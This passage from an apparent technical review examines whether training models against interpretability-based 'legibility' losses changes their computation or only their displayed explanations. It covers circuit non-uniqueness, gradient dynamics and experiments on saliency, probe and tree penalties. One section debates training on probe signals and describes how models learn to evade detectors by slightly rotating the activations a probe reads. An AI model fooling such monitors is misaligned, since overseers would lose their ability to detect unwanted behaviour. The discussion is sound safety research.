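Some of the ambiguity comes from using too few interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a model copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either node alone reproduces the model's outputs, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Intervening on single nodes resolves the ambiguity. If X is 1 and A is set to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0.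 Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full model under every such intervention.

### Many circuits and perhaps one mechanism

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that language models, too, can have several circuits that overlap little but are all faithful to the same behaviour. A model has so many subsets of connections that some different subsets must add up to nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in that vector won't change the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

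However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the copying task, a model is given "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and should produce "D". They kept the task the same, varied how common the words were, and repeated each extraction three times with new words.

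In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions from words of the same frequency. Yet in every model, the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's data. Connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on that range. Connections shared by at least three of the five word samples accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance, except in the smallest model, where accuracy was too low to tell. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks from a family of interchangeable subsets of connections that do the same copying.

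A test that finds no difference might just be insensitive, so they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and did not look for differences between word positions or inside individual components.

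*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2's name task. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Versions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same examples, but the circuits' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most common finding placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers.

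The circuits in the two studies differed in how well they performed the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method, and in all but the smallest model every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the least accurate were right about half the time, so many of them probably captured only fragments of the mechanism. Kappa stayed low for his largest circuits too, but those were right about 95% of the time, so the low agreement means only that they made different rare mistakes. The case for a single mechanism therefore looks stronger for circuits that do most of the task, though each study covered a narrow range of tasks and models.

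Researchers studying a legibility loss should test whether two circuits are interchangeable before concluding that the computation changed. How the circuits look is unreliable evidence, partly because circuits pruned from a network can be unfaithful to the intact network.

### Separating the factors in the data

Some legibility losses are designed to encourage disentanglement, in which each internal variable tracks one factor in the data, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They assume that two or more statistically independent hidden factors, z₁ to z_d, generate the data x, and that the learner sees only x.

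Under those assumptions, infinitely many reversible functions mix every factor into every output but leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged. The mixed factors generate exactly the same data as the originals. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with the same distribution, and z₁ controls size while z₂ controls brightness, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussian variables with that distribution. A representation that separates one pair must mix the other, and it is impossible to tell from any number of images which pair is the real one.

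The theorem covers learning without labels on arbitrary data. It therefore doesn't apply to a concept bottleneck whose training examples are labeled with size and brightness, and it doesn't rule out success on natural data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some methods might settle on the right factors because of structure in real data. Success still requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain solutions, that suits the data.

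Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods that each add a regulariser to the loss. The random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and nobody could have picked out the good models without labels.

Their models turn an image into a mean and a spread for each internal variable, then draw a random sample around the mean. Most of the legibility losses they tested discourage correlations between the sampled values, but researchers usually take the means as the representation. They found that as these losses were given more weight, the samples became less correlated but the means generally became more correlated. The one exception was a method whose loss acted on the means directly.

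### Matching a network to any algorithm

To determine whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. An alignment map does this by rewriting a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigning some of those coordinates to each variable. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change a variable in the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotations.

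Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly matched to any network, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
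- The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The match holds for interventions that use values actual inputs can produce. Roughly, it works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and return an activation that leads to the required answer. The analyst then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

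Their experiments dropped the theorem's last assumption. They tested an algorithm for the name task that tracks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was perfect even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the match followed the 410-million-parameter model's actual performance much more closely, and was nearly perfect only when training was complete.

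A natural response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, and even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task.

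Testing the map on new cases may be a better safeguard. Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map using one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the given cases, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider representations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that reversible changes within blocks, followed by rearranging the coordinates, preserve every causal account built on the blocks, as long as the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is also updated. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such account.

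Their example has two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each standing for a concept. Suppose we replace X₁ with Y₁, the XOR of X₁ and X₂, and keep X₂. The new pair holds the same information, since X₁ is the XOR of Y₁ and X₂. But setting X₁ to 0 now means copying X₂ into Y₁, because the first concept no longer has its own variable to set.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply to their results, which is that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. The dispute over dormant pathways was partly about whether this kind of usefulness is enough, since a patch that reliably changes the output is useful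 even if the network normally uses a different pathway.

The reply is reasonable for many purposes, and it also helps us decide whether training changed the pathway or only added a new display. We don't need a unique account of the whole computation to decide this. Overwriting m still distinguishes Model A, which uses m, from Model B, which doesn't, no matter how many ways we can describe the rest of either model.

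Prediction alone is a weaker standard. The display in Model B predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it.

### When a legibility loss narrows the possibilities

A legibility loss rules out a computation only if no display could make that computation look good. To make this precise, suppose a network's parameters divide into α, which determines the output pathway, and β, which affects only the explanation. The task loss then depends on α alone, and training tries to minimise

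T(α) + λR(α, β)

For each pathway, the lowest legibility loss that any display can achieve is

R*(α) = min over β of R(α, β)

If R* is the same for every pathway, the legibility loss affects only the choice of display, not which pathway is best, however large λ is. If R* varies, the loss favours pathways that even the best display cannot make look more legible than they are.

In the logit example, the choice of maps to penalise determines whether changing the explanation alone can satisfy the penalty. Let s be the strength with which the classifier relies on the coloured square, so that f₁ − f₂ = 2x₁ + sx₂. If R is the squared x₂ slope in the class 1 map, a suitable g cancels that slope and R* is zero for every s. If R is instead the sum of the squared x₂ slopes in both classes' maps, g cannot cancel both unless s is zero, because the slopes must differ by s. The best g makes them s/2 and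 −s/2, which gives R* = s²/2, or 4.5 at s = 3. R* then reaches zero only if the classifier stops using the coloured square.

Selecting among displays can make an explanation true without changing the computation. If people reward written explanations for how well they predict the effects of interventions, the looping program does best by printing "kept a running total", which is what it did. This can fail when people reward an explanation for sounding right, because a text generator can produce the same sentence whatever the classifier computes.

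Real networks rarely divide so neatly into a pathway and a display. When the two share weights, improving the display can disturb the pathway, especially if the network has few spare units. Méloux and colleagues found fewer possible explanations when they trained networks on several gates, which suggests that adding demands on shared weights can narrow the options. But the extra gates were additional outputs to compute rather than explanations to display, and having fewer possible explanations doesn't make the remaining ones easier to read.

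Architecture can more reliably narrow the range of possible computations. A strict concept bottleneck excludes every pathway that bypasses the concept scores, although it doesn't determine what else the scores might encode. If training penalizes the number of nonzero weights, a model can't lower that penalty by adding a separate computation for display, because the extra weights would increase it.

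## Which solution gradient descent is likely to reach

A network can often satisfy a legibility loss either by changing its output pathway or by adding a display. Gradient descent takes small steps from the network's current weights rather than comparing the two finished networks, so the result depends on which weight changes lower the legibility loss fastest and how those changes affect the answer. We can work through this by hand in a model with two hidden units.

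### One step in a two-unit model

The input is a single number x. The hidden state h = Ux has two units, and U holds one weight for each. The model outputs the answer y = w·h and displays the explanation e = v·h, where w and v also hold one weight per unit and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. As in Model B, the explanation never feeds into the answer. The legibility loss is R = (e − c)², where c is the target explanation.

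The gradient of R with respect to U is 2(e − c)xv. One step of size η, with loss weight λ, therefore changes the hidden state by −2ηλ(e − c)x²v and the output by

Δy = −2ηλ(e − c)(v·w)x²

The factor v·w is large when the answer and the explanation depend on similar directions in the hidden state. If v and w are orthogonal, the factor is zero and the gradient step does not change the answer.

For example, let x = 1, U = (1, 1), w = (1, 0), c = 3 and ηλ = 0.1. The answer uses only the first unit, so y = 1. With v = (0, 1), the explanation uses only the second unit. The step raises that unit to 1.4, so e rises from 1 to 1.4 and y stays at 1. With v = (1, 1), the step raises both units to 1.2, so e rises from 2 to 2.4 and y rises from 1 to 1.2.

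That disturbance might not last. If 1 was the correct answer, training U on both losses ends with the units at 1 and 2, where y = 1 and e = 3. The task loss returns the first unit, the only one the answer uses, to its original value. A shift in a model's answers early in training is therefore weak evidence that its pathway has changed permanently.

v and w might not stay orthogonal either, because training usually updates v as well. One step changes v by −2ηλ(e − c)h, and so changes v·w by −2ηλ(e − c)y. Unless y is zero or the explanation is already right, the next step on U will move the answer by an amount proportional to η², so the answer is unchanged only to first order in η.

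### Separate outputs in large networks

Two random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 units, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.016. In *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, Karakida and Akaho (2021) describe an exact version of this for infinitely wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their random starting values. In that regime, the gradients of different outputs are orthogonal, so training one output leaves the others unchanged. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) concludes that auxiliary tasks therefore can't speed up learning of the main output. A legibility loss on a separate output could likewise only add a displayed explanation in this regime.

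*How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) finds no benefit from joint training when the network's features are fixed in advance, as in the lazy regime. But it gives an example of another infinitely wide network in which one output learns which input matters more from the other's training, so width alone does not explain the lack of benefit. Practical networks also learn features, so the lazy result is a poor guide to them.

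Once features can change, training somewhat favors sharing them between tasks. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) studies simplified linear networks that learn two tasks at once with the smallest possible weights. If the tasks put weights a and b on a feature, that feature adds 2√(a² + b²) to the penalty on weight size. If the answer and the explanation each need a weight of 1, the total penalty is about 2.8 when they use the same feature and 4 when they use separate ones.

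This helps faithfulness, but the formula is symmetric. The explanation might switch to the features behind the answer, which would make it more faithful without changing the pathway, or the answer might switch to the features behind the explanation. Lippl and Lindsey also found that fine-tuning favours features the network learned in pretraining, so in an already trained model, the explanation is probably the one that changes.

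### Frozen models and bottlenecks

If developers freeze U and w and train only v, training can change the displayed explanation but not the model's computation. The explanation then comes from a probe, a small model that reads information from another network's activations. The probe may still accurately describe something the model uses.

At the other extreme, a narrow bottleneck computes the answer from the explanation alone, for instance as y = ae. Changing e then changes the answer by a times as much, unless a changes too. If the correct answer is 1 and the target explanation is 3, training can settle at e = 3 and a = 1/3. The input affects the answer only through e, but e may not mean what it is labeled as meaning, because concept scores can leak other information.

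Most legibility training falls between these extremes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a language model writes. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 frozen, the probe ranked an invented item above a genuine one about 85% of the time. When they also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers, that figure rose to 89%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%.

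A penalty for departing from the original model's next-word probabilities removed about 96% of the shift in those probabilities. The knowledge score recovered to 71.2%, and the probe kept about nine tenths of its improvement. The display therefore improved with hardly any change in what the model wrote. The adapters still altered the internals, so this doesn't prove that the model kept its original pathway.

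In a few examples, Obeso and colleagues noticed that models trained with little penalty became more cautious about facts without being trained to. This happened only when the probe read the last layer. This may be because the output weights read the same vector as the probe at that layer, so v·w has the most direct effect there.

### Spare capacity, loss weight and usefulness

If we shrink the example to one hidden unit u, with y = u and e = u, the unit has to be 1 for the answer and 3 for the explanation. The combined loss is lowest at

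u = (1 + 3λ)/(1 + λ)

The answer is 1.18 with λ = 0.1 and 2.82 with λ = 10. In the two-unit model, however, changing the display alone can bring the legibility loss to zero, so every positive λ leads to the same solution, with the correct answer and the target explanation. This may partly explain why Dembinsky and colleagues found that larger weights on their saliency losses had little further effect.

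*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves that in linear models, if the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, each task can have the solution it would have reached alone, without any transfer between tasks. An answer and a one-number explanation count as two tasks, so two shared units are enough. A smaller shared layer forces the tasks to interact, but one that is too small can make both worse.

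How much the answer and the explanation interfere depends on how much they have in common. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proves that the total information a shared layer can provide about all its tasks is at most its capacity plus the overlap between the tasks. A garment classifier can use a concept such as "has sleeves" for both its answer and its explanation, so a small layer can hold it without much loss. A fluent sentence that has little to do with the answer would compete with it for capacity.

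A model that already does well may not use a legible variable, even a useful one. In the two-unit model, the task loss (y − t)², where t is the correct answer, has the gradient 2(y − t)h with respect to w. When y = t this gradient is zero, so the task loss does not train the model to use the second unit for its answer, however informative that unit has become. A legibility loss should therefore be more likely to change the pathway if developers apply it early in training or use data on which the old pathway fails. In the clothing experiment, the coloured square was so reliable that few errors remained to train the network to use the garment.

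### Whether fine-tuning rewrites mechanisms

Developers often add a legibility loss to a pretrained model, so it matters how deeply fine-tuning usually changes its computation. An influential early answer was that fine-tuning adds a thin layer over existing mechanisms. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called this layer a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*.

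In one experiment, researchers pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned them to count b. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get those right by counting a and adding 1. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the ability to count b.

They also trained story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, and 30 steps of training to bring twists back raised this to 56%. A model pretrained on data without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The exceptions came mainly at a higher learning rate, which could change the attention patterns when the model couldn't use the old skill as a shortcut to fit the data.

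Later findings are more mixed. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a number-comparison task and found much the same circuit as before, with no change of mechanism in the attention head it examined closely. But *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studied tasks where fine-tuning improves performance considerably and found new circuits, which differed more in their connections than in their components. Those differences in connections may partly reflect the extraction method, since repeated extractions from a single unchanged model can also disagree about connections.

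Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced this behaviour through several stages of training in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. When they copied weights for the attention heads involved from a pretrained model into the finished assistant, the assistant followed hints about as often as before, so the difference between the two models did not lie in those weights. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, was enough to make it follow hints in a chat.

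The final stage of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two models, Gupta and colleagues took the versions from before and after this stage and swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between them. For hints that suggested an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. Training seems to have mostly changed when and how strongly the models used a circuit they already had.

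These studies suggest that fine-tuning tends to build on what a model already computes, so training with a legibility loss could leave the old computation in place and add a readable translation of it beside the answer. But none of the studies used a legibility loss, and the thin layers they describe do more than display a computation. The wrapper is part of the output pathway because the rule "count a and add 1" determines the answer. Changing how strongly a model uses an old circuit also changes that pathway.

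### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some researchers want to use interpretability tools to train models to behave better, not just to make their explanations readable. The usual objection is that such training ruins the tools. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

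The post explains why this is likely when developers put a probe's reading directly into the loss. An unwanted behaviour probably depends on circuits throughout the network, while the probe reads a single direction in the activations. Rotating the representation a little takes much less training than changing those circuits. In the two-unit model, the rotation corresponds to moving h along v while the answer depends on an orthogonal direction.

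Even so, the post supports training on interpretability signals if they are used as a reward in reinforcement learning. It argues that if the probe is initially accurate, most of the attempts that pass it are free of the misbehaviour, so training mainly reinforces good conduct. A commenter objected that training could still drift towards misbehaviour that the probe detects only weakly. The post concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence actively trying to subvert the probe.

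Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), accepts the usual objection for language models but thinks a different design might avoid it. His example is human compassion. Believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned picture of the world. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that the reward system responds to.

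In a simplified model, Byrnes describes desires as a linear function of beliefs, which fits the two-unit model well. If h stands for beliefs and w for desires, the reward is allowed to update w but not U or v. The reading v·h then stays the same while the behaviour w·h changes, the reverse of what happens with a probe on a frozen model. Byrnes does not consider this a complete solution. The reward can still reinforce a plan that escapes detection if one arises by chance, and language models do not separate beliefs from desires in this way.

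Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from each example, then choosing which lessons to keep. If the training text solves maths problems in pirate slang, developers might want the model to learn the maths but not the slang. Goodfire accepts that simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the slang, and that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. Its principle is to avoid fighting the gradient, and one of its proposals is to compute the reward from a frozen copy of the model, so that the trained model can't increase its reward by rotating its own activations.

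In experiments that trained models against detectors, some models learned to evade the detector. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), however, training reduced the unwanted behaviour and the detector still worked afterwards.

The two sides partly agree. Byrnes and Goodfire both try to stop the training signal from directly reshaping the activations that the tool reads, which is the risk the objection raises. Their protection against indirect effects is weaker, since a model can also change its behaviour in ways that the tool scores well for the wrong reasons. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but acknowledges that this protects less if both sets rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information.

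## Experiments that penalise saliency maps and other attributions

An attribution is an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. Saliency maps are the most familiar kind. Many attributions are differentiable, so developers can add them to the loss and improve them by gradient descent. Several groups that did so also checked whether the model's behaviour changed along with its maps.

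### The input-gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. The marks form a table A, in which Aₙd is 1 if pixel d of image n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, where pₙₖ is the probability of class k for image n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. The middle term is the legibility loss. It takes the slope of the summed log probabilities of all classes with respect to each pixel, then adds up the squares of the slopes at marked pixels. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink slopes at irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge them at relevant ones, because a confident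 classifier can have small slopes everywhere.

Adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it cannot lower this penalty. In the earlier two-class example, f₁ − f₂ = 2x₁ + sx₂, where s is how strongly the classifier relies on the coloured square. The penalty on x₂ is (1 − 2p₁)²s². When the classifier is 90% sure of class 1, the penalty is 0.64s², and the network can lower it only by relying less on the square or by becoming less sure. When p₁ is exactly one half, the penalty is zero, however large s is. The penalty therefore constrains the function, though only its slopes at the training images. Two networks with the same probabilities for every input receive the same penalty, so it does not constrain the mechanism that produces those probabilities.

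In their best-known experiment, Ross and colleagues added a small grey swatch to a corner of each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset. In the training images, the swatch's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the brightness identified the digit. In the test images, the brightness was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, while the same network trained and tested without swatches scored 96%. Penalising slopes at the swatches brought test accuracy back to that level. This is good evidence that the network had stopped depending on the swatch, because the test measures the network's behaviour without relying on any map.

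Ross and colleagues also built small images in which two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class the four corner pixels matched and three pixels at the top all differed, and in the other class neither was true. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising slopes at the corners made them learn the other rule, though over a wide range of penalty strengths they used a mixture of both. When Ross and colleagues penalised both sets of pixels, accuracy fell to chance, as it should if the penalty removes the network's dependence on those pixels rather than hiding it. They caution that this took a penalty so strong that the low accuracy may be misleading.

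The clothing experiment had a similar shortcut, but the attribution losses improved accuracy much less there, possibly because Dembinsky and colleagues divided each saliency map by its total, so only the share of saliency inside the garment counted. A network can raise that share by becoming more sensitive to the garment while staying just as sensitive to the square. The two experiments also used different networks, images and penalty strengths, so this may not be the main reason.

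Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks using one kind of saliency map and examined them with six explanation methods. The improvement carried over to the other gradient-based methods, but it was weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the network had largely stopped using the shortcut, those three methods should have shown it too. They also note that other researchers have changed attribution maps while barely changing the predictions.

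### Rewarding models that a straight line can describe

Another approach leaves the choice of features to the model and rewards it for being easy to explain. Tools such as LIME explain a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a linear formula to the resulting outputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they mislead people if the formula fits badly. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced ExpO, which trains the model so that such formulas fit well.

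For each training example, ExpO samples points around it, runs the model on them and fits the best linear formula to the outputs. The penalty is the average squared gap between the formula and the model. Suppose a model returns −1, −1, 1 and 1 at the points −2, −1, 1 and 2. The best line is 0.6x, which misses by 0.2 at the outer points and 0.4 at the inner ones, so the penalty is 0.1. Any linear model, such as 0.6x or 50x, would have a penalty of zero. Each step is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the model to reduce the penalty. Because the fitting takes a lot of computation when there are many features, Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that needs less, which alters one randomly chosen feature at a time.

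On seven regression datasets, the full version reduced the error of LIME's explanations by at least about 20% and usually by more than half. It did not make the models noticeably less accurate, and some became slightly more accurate. For one house in a housing-price dataset, the version that needs less computation cut the explanation's error from 1.15 to 0.02.

Plumb and colleagues then asked people to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by the explanations. The 54 participants whose results they kept needed an average of 8.00 changes with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which model's explanations were more useful, 28 chose the ExpO model, 11 chose the ordinary model and 15 had no preference. Most of those who preferred the ordinary model said it let them reach the target quickly or easily. Plumb and colleagues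 suspect that luck helped these participants, because the ordinary model's explanations were less accurate and its predicted price could jump unexpectedly into the target range.

LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so its explanations could not have become this much more accurate unless ExpO had changed the function itself. But ExpO constrains only the function's shape near the training data, and many different internal computations can produce a nearly linear function. The penalty also does not favour sensible reasons for a prediction, since a classifier whose output rose linearly with the brightness of a coloured square would satisfy it perfectly.

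### Rewarding networks that a small tree can imitate

A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 25. People can follow a small tree by hand. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained networks to make predictions that a small tree could reproduce, a method they call tree regularisation.

At intervals during training, they ran the network on a set of reference inputs and fitted a decision tree to its yes-or-no predictions. They penalised the tree's average path length, which is the number of tests it applies to a typical input. Fitting a tree involves abrupt choices, so the path length has no slope for gradient descent to follow. They therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used the slope of that estimate.

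The path length depends only on the network's predictions for the reference inputs. Tree regularisation therefore constrains the network's function but not its mechanism, since nothing in the network has to correspond to the tree's splits. The estimate, however, is computed from the weights, so training could in principle find weights that lower it without shortening the tree, much as a model can learn to produce activations that a probe misclassifies. Wu and colleagues report that the estimate followed the true path length during training.

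One test of the method used hospital records from 11,786 patients with sepsis. At path lengths of 2 to 10, the tree-regularised networks ranked patients by risk more accurately than networks with standard weight penalties, by 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital was odder, as it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one.

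The tree and the network agreed on 81 to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was 81% for predicting death in hospital, so the tree's prediction differed from the network's for nearly one patient in five. The tree is best seen as a summary of the network's behaviour. Training never required the network to reason as the tree does, so a doctor who reads the tree as the network's reasoning could be wrong.

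The myeloma study by Rachidi and colleagues also pulled predictions towards those of a simple model. A second penalty in the study pulled each patient's prediction towards the average outcome for their stage of disease. The enzyme LDH, one of the measures that define the stages, became the most important feature, but accuracy mostly fell below that of the unpenalised network. Function-level penalties can clearly change what a model relies on, but how good the change is depends on the simpler rule that developers choose.

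### Random targets in visual question answering

In all these experiments, the extra loss might have improved performance for reasons unrelated to the content of the explanations. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this with placebo losses in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about a picture. Models often answer from the question alone. For example, if "no" is the usual answer to yes-or-no questions in the training data, a model can do well by answering "no" without using the picture.

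The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this habit because its common answers differ between training and test. Two methods had improved accuracy on it by about 8 to 10 percentage points, supposedly by making models rely on the right part of the image. Both measure how steeply the probability of an answer changes with the features of each image region. HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) penalises the model when these slopes rank the regions differently from people. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one. Both losses constrain the function the model computes, because the slopes are derivatives of its answer probabilities.

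Shrestha and colleagues started from a standard model, UpDn, which scored 40.1%. They fine-tuned copies of it with the human-marked regions, with the marks reversed so that irrelevant regions scored highest, and with random scores. The random scores stayed fixed in one version and changed on every pass through the data in another. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Regions rewarded | HINT | SCR |
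|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Statistical tests found no significant difference between the human-marked, irrelevant and random versions of either method. That alone doesn't prove them equal, but their averages also differ by at most 0.2 points. HINT with human marks and the other HINT versions were both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92% of questions. The irrelevant and random versions matched each other slightly more often, on 94 to 97% of questions, so the human marks may have had a small effect. Comparing repeated runs with identical marks would help show whether they did.

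Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the regions mattered at all by replacing the attribution loss with one that didn't depend on the image, although the model still received the images as input. The new loss pushed the model's score for every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model's accuracy was 48.9%, between those of HINT and SCR.

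They argue that all these losses stop the model from fitting the training answers so closely, which makes it rely less on guessing from the question. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%. Almost the whole gain came from yes-or-no questions, where "no" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test. HINT with human marks raised accuracy on those from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with a number as the answer, many of which require finding and counting objects. On VQAv2, a related dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, which should not have happened if the model had learned to look in the right place.

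The human marks had some effect on the attributions. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three most relevant. By this measure, HINT and SCR both did better with the human marks than with irrelevant or random ones, but 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's were still improperly grounded. A second measure, the correlation between the model's slopes and human scores, gave mixed results. For HINT, it rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human marks and to about 0.05 with random ones. For SCR, it was higher with the irrelevant regions (0.06) than with the relevant ones (0.03).

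The extra training changed the attributions, but the accuracy gain did not come from that change. Neither of the two original hypotheses describes this result well, because the models' answers also changed a great deal, which means the training affected more than the displayed explanation. Without the placebo versions, an 8-point gain alongside better maps would have looked like strong evidence for the changed-pathway hypothesis.

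### Whether poor data hid the benefit

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) repeated the random control with a broader method and got a different result. The method combines two attribution losses with two losses on altered inputs, one training the model to answer from the marked regions alone and the other training it to be unsure when those regions are missing. On CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact marks, accuracy on questions with shifted answer patterns was 36.8% without guidance, 43.8% with correct marks and 33.3% with random marks. The order was the same on two other datasets.

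The content of the marks clearly mattered here, but the random marks were not a neutral control. They trained the model to be unsure even when it could see the relevant objects, which probably explains why they did worse than no guidance. Part of the benefit also did not depend on the marks. Used by itself, training on only the marked regions raised accuracy by 4.1 points, while training on random subsets of regions raised it by 2.3.

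The attribution losses may have helped as well. Rewarding agreement between the model's slopes and the human marks, with no other extra loss, raised accuracy to 41.6%. But the full VisFIS model, which was the most accurate, had explanations that correlated less with the marks than the unguided model's did (0.23 versus 0.29). Ying and colleagues found that similarity to the marks predicted correct answers when the explanation was faithful, but made almost no difference when it was unfaithful. Among faithful explanations, the answer was right about 90% of the time when similarity was very high and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest.

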